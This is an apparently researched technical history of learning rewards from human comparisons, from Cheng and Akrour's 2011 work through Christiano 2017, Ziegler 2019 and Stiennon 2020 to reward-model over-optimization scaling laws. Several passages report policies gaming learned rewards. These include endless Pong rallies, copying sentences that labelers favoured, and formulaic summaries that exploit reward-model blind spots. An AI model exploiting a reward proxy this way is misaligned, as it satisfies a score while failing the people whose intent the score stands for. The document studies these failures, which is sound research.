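In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared two actions in the same state. They objected to numerical rewards because these are often arbitrary. They cited a medical treatment study that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. Any finite number implies that enough small benefits can outweigh a death, and an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms. In a follow-up article, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues added that researchers often make up such numbers only because their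 algorithms require them. Comparisons can also be easier to get. A game player may see after a short look ahead that one move is better than another, long before anyone knows by how much.

Their algorithm trains a separate model for each pair of actions and combines the models' votes into a ranking. With 17 actions, that takes 136 models. They tested it on balancing a pole and on driving an underpowered car out of a valley. An earlier method learned from a state only if one action clearly beat all the others, but the new one could also learn from a state with two equally good actions and a bad one.

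Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, used comparisons of complete behaviours. They had in mind swarms of small robots, where an engineer may recognise good swarm behaviour but not know what to reward in a single robot, and can hardly demonstrate the right behaviour by controlling one. The robot performs a behaviour, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The algorithm describes each behaviour by the share of time the robot spent in each situation its sensors recorded, and finds weights for these shares that reproduce the expert's ranking. The weighted sum gives an estimated score for any behaviour. The robot then tries new behaviours on its own and shows the expert only one that combines a high estimated score with some novelty.

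In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate. A year later, in *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers had the expert compare each new behaviour only with the best one so far.

In these tests, both 2011 algorithms learned from simulated preferences rather than a person's. Akrour's "expert" was a program that preferred whichever robot got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and Cheng's team derived the preferences from total rewards in repeated simulations. Numbers that the algorithms never received therefore determined the preferences, much as BLEU determined the simulated ratings in translation.

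In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) sort the field by what the algorithm learns from the preferences. An algorithm can adjust the policy directly, learn to predict which of two options the expert would prefer, as Cheng's did, or learn a numerical score, as Akrour's did. The advantage of a numerical score is that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it as a reward.

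### How Christiano's method works

Christiano and colleagues also learned a numerical score, using three processes that ran at the same time. The agent played and trained its policy on predicted rewards, people compared clips of its play, and a reward model trained on their choices. Each process passed its latest results to the next without waiting for it to finish.

A person sees two video clips from the agent's recent play, each one to two seconds long. In the Atari games, a clip covers 25 steps. The person can pick either clip, call it a tie or answer "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't judge. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair.

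**Loss.** The reward model r̂ predicts a reward for every step. The researchers add these rewards over each clip and train r̂ by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the two sums. For example, if the predicted rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 in a three-step clip A and 0, 0.1 and −0.2 in clip B, the sums are 0.7 and −0.1, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 0.69. People don't mark which moment made a clip better, so r̂ can learn this only from many comparisons in which similar moments appear in different clips. Training still produces a reward for each step, which the early translation systems lacked.

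People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is easy. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Suppose the clips' predicted reward sums differ by 10 and someone picks the worse clip. That mistake adds a penalty of about 10 under the original formula but about 3 with the adjustment, so it distorts the model much less.

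The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. The policy's reward was the average of the models' rescaled predictions.

**Choice of queries.** The algorithm also uses the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict which clip people will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 that people will prefer clip A, a person's answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three give 0.8, the answer will probably add little.

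**Policy training.** For Atari games, the researchers used A2C, the actor-critic method in Nguyen's team's later paper on translation. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Both methods used nearly the same settings as they would for an ordinary reward. The researchers asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

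### Results against the true reward

Most of the tasks were standard tests with a known reward, such as the score in a game. The researchers hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure the result. They blacked out the score on the screen. In the usual version of the robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. The researchers removed this early ending because the agent could have learned something about the goal from it.

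| Task | Human comparisons | Who compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Contractors; one of the researchers for two tasks | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning in most games |
| Backflips | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Researchers | Moved forward on one leg |
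| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Researchers | Mostly level, but confused by changes of background |

As a second comparison, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward answered in place of the humans. In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. In most Atari games, they worked as well as the program's or slightly worse. With the program's answers, the agent came close to the results of ordinary training on *Pong* and *BeamRider* but did not match them on *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. With human answers, it failed to finish the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

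Agents sometimes learned better from human comparisons than from the true reward. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent gets points for overtaking, but it rarely overtakes by driving at random. Contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn before it passed its first car. A four-legged robot also learned better from people than from the program, since the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

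The results from human comparisons come from single runs, whereas the others are averages over three or five runs. Small differences between the results from people and those from the program therefore mean little. The overall finding is much more reliable because it holds across many tasks.

This evidence is unusually clear because the true reward is known. When a policy gets a high predicted reward but a low game score, the reward model must be wrong. Text has no true score to check against, and BLEU is a poor substitute, so researchers eventually have to collect new human ratings.

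The contractors received instructions on what to prefer. For the one-legged hopping robot, for instance, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes. The experiment therefore tests how well comparisons can convey a stated goal. For text, it also matters what happens when raters disagree about what is good, as the Heidelberg students did about clumsy translations, and the experiment doesn't test that.

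The backflip is closer to the problem with text because nobody had a reward function for it. The researchers took less than an hour to train a simulated robot to do one, and they judged the result by watching. But success was easy to see, and the people giving the feedback had also designed the method.

### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with parts of the method removed, using the program's answers instead of people's. The most striking effect came from not collecting new comparisons during training. When the reward model trained only on comparisons from the beginning, it captured part of the true reward, and the policy then maximised that part. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that went on forever. The reward model did not penalise this. A policy gets into different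 situations as it learns, so a reward model that was accurate for early play can be badly wrong about later play. Translation systems trained on old logs run the same risk.

Choosing pairs by disagreement was less valuable, and in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call it a crude approximation to asking the most informative question.

Clip length made a large difference in the robotics tasks. With single frames, the agent would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they needed rose in proportion to clip length. The researchers used clips of roughly that length.

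The last test is the most relevant to the dispute over ratings and comparisons. The program gave the true total reward of each clip instead of picking the better clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by regression. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much. If three clips have rewards of 2, 3 and 500, predicting 450 for the last one adds 2,500 to the squared error, while mixing up the first two adds only 2. Regression therefore mainly fits the largest rewards. With comparisons, the penalty for the third clip is almost zero once the model scores it well above the others.

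In the Atari games, the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed the problem of scale. Neither comparisons nor scores were then consistently better across games. This fits the later Heidelberg result, where all ratings lay between 0 and 1 and the reward model trained on ratings did better.

The test used a program's exact scores, so we can't draw conclusions about human raters from it. Christiano and colleagues report no measurements to support their impression that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

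### Inherited parts and a new scale

Most parts of the 2017 method already existed. Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach, learning a reward from preferences and then maximising it, is the same as in Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014. Their use of short clips closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who tested the idea only with computed preferences. Their way of choosing queries resembles that in 2014 work by Christian Daniel and colleagues, and the Bradley-Terry formula is much older. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also describes the 2017 paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep networks. How much credit the 2017 paper deserves as the origin of RLHF is a separate dispute.

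Christiano 2017's new contribution was to scale learning from human comparisons to more complex tasks. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom and used hand-designed features. Christiano's robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and in the Atari games both the policy and the reward model worked directly from images. These larger networks required changes such as parallel training and several reward models. People made about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments but spent less than ten times as long on them, because they judged short clips instead of complete behaviours.

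People also saw little of what the agent did. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. The reward model supplied the reward for the remaining steps. Christiano and colleagues estimate that this reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. Five thousand comparisons took around five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about $25.

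## Learned rewards for text, from Ziegler 2019 to Stiennon 2020

Summarization became the main test of learned rewards after the small translation experiment of 2018, although text has no game score to check a reward model against. ROUGE, the standard summarization metric, had already proved a poor reward.

### Ratings and comparisons in Darmstadt

In 2018 Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, set out to improve on the Heidelberg pairwise method. Their system, *APRIL* (unrelated to Akrour's robot algorithm of the same name), summarises a group of news articles by selecting sentences from them. The researchers saw two reasons why the Heidelberg method needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons. First, it tends to show users pairs that the model rates far apart in quality, which quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but takes a long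 time to find the best. Second, it uses each comparison for a single update and then discards it.

The Darmstadt system first collects comparisons from a user and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the possible summaries of the articles. A reinforcement learning agent then builds summaries, and its reward is the summary's place in the ranking, so a summary ranked above 90% of the others gets 0.9. Every comparison affects every reward, and the agent can keep training after the user has left. The researchers tested the system with 10 and 100 comparisons.

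Most of the comparisons came from simulated users, who preferred the summary with the higher weighted sum of three ROUGE scores. Some of these users made mistakes, especially when the two scores were close. When the scores differed by 0.5 on a scale that runs to about 3, the more careful simulated user picked the worse summary 16% of the time and the less careful one 38%. The researchers also tested their system with real users and report that it beat the Heidelberg method there too. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, add that people found it easy to give reliable preferences between summaries. But each ranking covers only one group of articles, so the user has to start again for the next group.

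Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, removed this limitation by training a reward model that can score a summary of any news article. They trained it on ratings from an earlier project, in which five crowd workers rated each of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles as −1, 0 or 1. The reward model reads the article and the summary, and needs no reference summary.

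The researchers trained it on the same ratings in two ways. One was regression on the average rating. The other treated the summary with the higher average rating as the preferred one and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to these preferences. The table gives the correlation with human ratings of summaries that the model had not seen.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 |
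| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 |
| Reward model, regression | 0.487 |
| Reward model, preferences derived from ratings | 0.505 |

Reward models trained on preferences derived from ratings did better than those trained on the ratings themselves in all six network designs tested, though often only slightly. In the Heidelberg study, the reward model trained on ratings had done better, perhaps because it had twice as many targets to learn from. In this study there are more preferences than ratings, since five rated summaries of one article give ten pairs. Each pair also draws on ten people's ratings, so it varies less than one person's choice would.

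In their final test, Böhm and colleagues took an existing summarization system and replaced its ROUGE reward with the learned one. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, while ROUGE-L fell from 38.5 to 37.5. Like Paulus's result, this suggests that a higher ROUGE score doesn't guarantee better ratings from readers, though the test was tiny. As in the Heidelberg work, the reward model worked without anyone comparing texts.

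### A language model as writer and judge

Also in September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published OpenAI's first results on text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model trained to predict the next token of web pages. One copy became the policy. Another became the reward model, after the researchers replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Both therefore began with considerable knowledge of language, whereas the Heidelberg reward model had to acquire it from 90,000 simulated ratings.

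Labelers saw one input and four possible outputs and picked the best. Reading a long article takes time, and offering four summaries instead of two spreads that time over more information. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

loss = −log [ exp(r(chosen)) / Σ exp(r(each option)) ]

If the reward model scores four summaries at 2, 1, 0 and 0, it predicts that a labeler will pick the first with probability 0.61. The penalty is 0.49 if the labeler picks the first and 1.49 if they pick the second. The choice doesn't show how the three rejected summaries compare with one another.

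Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They write that, at best, such ratings carry more information per judgement than comparisons. But two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their standards shifted as the policy improved. Many scores also clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by answering in that range. These problems with hired workers are practical reasons to prefer comparisons, but the researchers published no figures on how well a reward model trained on the ratings would have done.

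Ziegler et al. trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. Each run used two million sampled texts, so even a reward model trained on the largest set of human choices, which had 60,000, had to score more than thirty times as many texts.

### The KL penalty

To keep the policy close to texts that the reward model could judge, Ziegler's team adopted the penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used for chatbots. The reward for output y given input x becomes

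R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, ρ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which with natural logarithms has the unit nat.

With a β of 0.1, the penalty changes the rewards for the earlier translations of "Das ist mir Wurst". If training raises the probability of "I don't care" from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio is 4, its logarithm is 1.39, and the reward drops from 0.9 to 0.76. If the probability of the sausage sentence falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the logarithm is −2.30, and the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.43. The penalty therefore discourages the model from abandoning outputs that the starting model favoured, and from concentrating on a few new ones.

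The best possible policy under this reward gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). The next table applies this formula to the three translations and gives the true expected reward. The last column assumes the reward model makes the mistake from the background section, giving the sausage sentence 1.0 instead of 0.2.

| β | Accurate reward model | Faulty reward model |
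|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

A strong penalty limits the harm from a faulty reward model, but it also limits the benefit from an accurate one, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy.

Runs with the same KL penalty coefficient β sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, Ziegler's team therefore set a target KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it when the policy was too close. In a run without the penalty, a policy trained to write cheerful continuations of passages from novels instead produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

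A programming error showed that the penalty keeps text natural but doesn't control its content. One night the error reversed the reward, which trained the policy to produce the outputs labelers liked least, but left the penalty in place. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and by morning the model answered every prompt, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text.

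### Cheerful continuations and copied summaries

In two style tasks, the policy wrote a 24-token continuation of an excerpt from a novel. Labelers picked the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. They preferred policies trained on 5,000 of these choices to the starting model in 88% of cases for positive tone and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no further gain. The researchers also trained a policy using rewards from a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to recognise positive text. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases.

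Summarization needed more data and produced stranger results. The researchers collected 60,000 human choices for news articles and another 60,000 for Reddit posts. The table shows how often a majority of three labelers preferred the trained policy's summary to the alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
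| Human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the policy's summaries. The policy had therefore probably not mastered summarization. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarizing Reddit posts, and 98% when summarizing news articles. It was selective about what it copied. For instance, it usually skipped greetings at the start of a post, but the starting model did too.

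The advantage of copying is accuracy. The supervised model's typical faults included swapping names and merging sentences that didn't belong together. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model and found 26 of the copying policy's accurate, but only 8 of the supervised model's. The instructions told labelers to penalise false statements and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is also quick to check, so labelers in a hurry had a reason to favour it.

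Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their labelers had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers intended, and the agreement rates support this. Two researchers choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post picked the same one 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. According to the appendix, a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time (the main text says 46%, which the appendix lists as agreement between labelers). The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences and the policy had optimized for them. The workforce that supplied the training data also made the judgments behind every win rate in the table.

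The researchers put much of the blame on live data collection. Labelers judged the current policy's outputs while it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. For summaries, this gave better results than collecting all the judgements on the starting model's outputs. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the live version in 64% of cases according to the results table, or 71% according to the introduction. For style, it made no difference. But labelers had to answer quickly, and by the time quality checks caught a bad labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The software was also hard to debug. The researchers proposed working in batches instead, collecting judgements, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collecting judgements of the new policy's outputs.

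### Reddit posts, in three steps

OpenAI followed this plan a year later. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models of the GPT-3 type, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and concentrated on Reddit. People who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and a public collection holds about three million such posts. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships.

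A supervised model, trained on the authors' own summaries, served as the starting point. Three steps followed, which OpenAI later reused for InstructGPT:

1. Sample summaries of a post from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised model and the author, and have labelers pick the better one in each pair.
2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. Train the policy with PPO to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty.

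The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer. With two summaries per choice, its loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty,

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Labelers actually marked their answers on a nine-point scale that ran from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other. The loss uses only the direction. Comparisons marked with low confidence taught the reward model less than the others, but leaving them out made it worse.

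The final set contained 64,832 comparisons. The researchers had repeated the three steps without a fixed plan, choosing the sources for each batch as they saw fit. In more than 8,000 of the comparisons, both summaries came from the same policy, which had already been trained against an earlier reward model. These comparisons matter because they gave the new reward model examples of the kind of text that optimisation produces. Christiano's team had similarly kept collecting comparisons during training.

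With β at 0.05, the final policy with 1.3 billion parameters was 18 nats from its starting model, and the one with 6.7 billion was 14 nats from its own. At 14 nats, a typical summary from the trained policy is about 1.2 million times as probable as it was under the supervised model, or about 1.4 times per token over 40 tokens. The larger model's average deduction was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points of reward.

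### Training the labelers

The largest change from 2019 was in how OpenAI managed its labelers. It hired them through a freelancing site and two labelling companies and paid them by the hour. During paid training, new labelers compared summaries and immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

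The labeling task also changed. Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would have missed. The instructions then asked them to consider, roughly in this order, whether the summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and was accurate.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. The hired labelers had therefore become as good a guide to a researcher's opinion as another researcher was. These figures can't be compared directly with those in Ziegler 2019, because they come from choices between two options, where chance agreement is 50%, and Ziegler's come from choices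 among four.

Taking the majority choice of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% for a single labeler to 77% on the same items. OpenAI still collected only one judgement for most pairs, choosing to cover more pairs instead of making each judgement more reliable. When researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from people overlooking things rather than from differences in taste.

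### Win rates and length

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit authors had written.

| Model | Preferred to the author's summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion | 61% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | about 70% |

The smallest model trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger human-feedback model's summaries got the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart's and 23% for those written by the people who wrote the posts. The biggest improvement was in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary included.

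A longer summary can cover more, and the trained policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length, which was still about 65% for the larger model. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model, though a regression can't remove every effect of length.

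Stiennon's policies did not learn to mostly copy from the post, as Ziegler's had. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries appeared in the same order in the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. Simple copying from Reddit posts also did poorly with Stiennon's labelers, whereas Ziegler's labelers had preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's summary 97% of the time. The two studies filtered their posts differently, but a reversal this large is the best evidence that the earlier result came from the labelers and their instructions.

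Stiennon and colleagues applied the Reddit models to CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training, and labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The results differed from those on Reddit posts.

| Summary | Trained on news summaries | Average length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | – | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | Yes | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written reference | – | 314 | 5.54 |
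| Supervised, 6.7 billion | Yes | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | No | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | No | 127 | 4.41 |

Human feedback on Reddit posts improved summaries of news by 0.84 points, bringing them close to those of a model trained on news, so the policy had learned something about summarising in general. The paper's abstract correctly describes the summaries as nearly as good as the human references, but the references are a low standard here, and copying the opening of the article beat every system.

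Surprised, the researchers reread 20 cases in which a labeler had strongly preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" that news sites had written for readers who could already see the headline. So Ziegler's labelers were probably at least partly right to prefer copied sentences for news articles, even if they were wrong about Reddit posts.

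### One standard for training and testing

Using people as the final judges was a clear advance on most of the translation studies, which had trained on human or simulated ratings and then reported BLEU. But the test was not independent of the training. OpenAI's researchers defined a good summary, trained labelers to apply that definition, rewarded the policy for meeting it, and had labelers with the same training compare the results. The competing summaries were not written to meet that definition. Reddit authors write theirs for amusement or convenience, and the supervised models learned to imitate them. A win rate of 70% shows that the policy meets OpenAI's standard better than the Reddit authors do, but Reddit readers were not asked whether they agreed.

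Ziegler's team had called it "perilous" to have the same people train and evaluate a model, because training rewards the model for exploiting their peculiarities. Training the labelers reduced this danger but did not remove it. Because the labelers agreed closely with the researchers, any exploitable peculiarities that remained were ones the researchers shared.

A fairer baseline would have been a supervised model trained on summaries that the labelers wrote themselves, using the same thousands of hours they spent comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say this baseline would have been prohibitively expensive and leave it for later work. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning from comparisons and how much from having carefully instructed people supply the data.

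No one trained a reward model on ratings at this scale. The labelers gave ratings from 1 to 7, but only to evaluate finished models. To support its use of comparisons, the paper cites a study of chatbot evaluation in a footnote. That study and Ziegler's difficulties with the ten-point scale were reasonable grounds for choosing comparisons. But the success of the 2020 system is evidence for the combination of reward models, larger language models and careful labeling. It doesn't show that comparisons worked better than ratings would have.

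### The reward model against ROUGE

The researchers measured how often the summary that a labeler chose from a pair also got the higher score under various scoring methods. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a method couldn't do well just by giving higher scores to the better model's summaries.

| Judge | Pairs from the supervised model | Pairs from the human-feedback model |
|---|---|---|
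| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Longer summary wins | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

On the better summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance and worse than picking the longer summary. The larger reward model matched a second labeler in both columns, within the margin of error. Judging gets harder as summaries improve because the remaining differences are small.

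As a further test, the researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. Best-of-N sampling, as this is called, involves no training, so it isolates the quality of the score. Selecting by ROUGE helped a little and then stopped helping. Selecting by any of the reward models produced a much higher win rate.

Labelers and researchers also tested the reward models on altered summaries. When someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time, though counting shared words would mostly miss the difference. But when a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 63 to 66% of the time (the main text and the appendix differ). The model also scored a post's title repeated twice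 above the title alone in 42% of cases. The smaller model gave summaries higher scores if someone added "What should I do?" at the end, even for posts that told an embarrassing story and asked for no advice. Most of its training posts did ask for advice.

Collecting more comparisons would have removed such faults only slowly. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

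### When the predicted reward rises and readers turn away

A policy can learn to exploit each of these blind spots. Stiennon's team tested how far they could optimize policies against a reward model before the summaries got worse. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare the results with the summaries written by the original posters. This is now known as the over-optimization experiment.

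At first, the reward model's predicted preference and people's actual preference rose together. Then the actual preference levelled off and declined while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, people rated summaries with higher reward model scores as worse. The most extreme policy was 250 nats from its starting model, more than ten times as far as OpenAI's final policies.

The policy's summaries all follow one pattern. A tenant's post about a broken refrigerator became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by complaints about damage to the lease and a plea for help. A post by someone who had put off taking up gymnastics got almost the same text with a different subject. These summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. Presumably the reward model had learned that good summaries state a problem, mention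 what the author has tried and ask for advice, and the policy found a formula that does all three in every summary.

The failure resembles the one in Paulus's work, where training on ROUGE produced fragments full of likely words. Stiennon and colleagues also note over-optimization with ROUGE, and in their best-of-N test, summary quality peaked much earlier with ROUGE than with the learned reward. A learned reward therefore gives better results than ROUGE before it also fails.

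The experiment is valuable because people made the final judgment. But it covers only one reward model, one task and a few policies, because each point on the curve requires new human comparisons.

### Later measurements of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a cheaper way to draw the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled pairs of outputs, other reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the learners. The gold model could then score every policy at almost no cost. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

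R = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen here for illustration, the gold score is 1.4 at a divergence of 4 nats, 1.8 at 20 nats and −1.6 at 250.

Larger policies did better overall but over-optimized about as much as smaller ones. The KL penalty raised the learned reward that a policy could reach at a given distance, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In this setting, the penalty slowed optimization, and stopping the training earlier would apparently have done as well.

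Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, these methods still over-optimize and the 2022 formula fits them well. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

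Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined the 2020 finding. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls over-optimization the best-known challenge in the field. Its listed remedies include using several reward models and treating disagreement among them as a warning, an idea similar to the three reward models in Christiano's experiments. Another remedy is to keep updating the reward model while the policy trains, which *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does using information from the policy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern of over-optimization is consistent across methods and model sizes. The survey adds that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final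 system on human judgements kept out of training, because a high reward alone is weak evidence of quality.

The newest work changes the shape of the curve more than the conclusion drawn from it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law explains 97 to 99% of the variation and fits better than the alternatives they tried, both for best-of-N sampling and for direct adjustment of the policy's probabilities. They compare the process to the simple task of picking from a series of random draws with the help of a noisy judge.

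The simplest version of such a task shows why the predicted reward rises faster than quality. Suppose that quality and the judge's error are independent, that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is their sum. The best-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1, and the best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. The judge's error makes up the difference, which grows with the number of candidates. Quality still rises in this example. For it to fall, as it did with the Reddit summaries, the reward model's errors have to grow faster than quality as the texts become more unusual.

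## Who is credited, and how the name RLHF narrowed

By the end of 2020, researchers had published every main part of the method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. The parts came from work on robots, search engines, translation and chatbots. People who have written the method's history disagree about whom to credit, partly because they use the name RLHF for different things.

### Who published what first

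The table gives an early clear statement of each idea, and the main reason someone might dispute the entry.

| Idea | Date | Who | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward for an agent | 2001 | Isbell and colleagues | Earlier examples may exist |
| A model of that reward | 2008 | Knox and Stone | TAMER used the model to pick the next action, not to train a separate policy |
| Learning from comparisons | 2009 for search engines, 2011 for agents | Yue and Joachims; Akrour and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Some histories don't count search engines |
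| One score for one whole output | 2015 | Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy; Chang and colleagues | Saluja, Lane and Zhang used yes-or-no judgements of translations in 2012 |
| Learning from logs, for text | 2017 | Lawrence and colleagues | The standard correction for logged data dates from 1983 |
| Reward model from human judgements, for text | May 2018 | Kreutzer and colleagues | An eBay study had tried it a month earlier |
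| KL penalty for a pretrained generator | 2017 | Jaques and colleagues | Control theorists used similar penalties earlier |
| The full procedure at scale | 2019 and 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues | Böhm and colleagues did similar work on a smaller scale in 2019 |

Credit for reward models depends on whether a failed attempt counts. The eBay study, which Kreutzer also led, trained a reward model on shoppers' star ratings but did not improve the translations. The May 2018 study was the first of the two to succeed.

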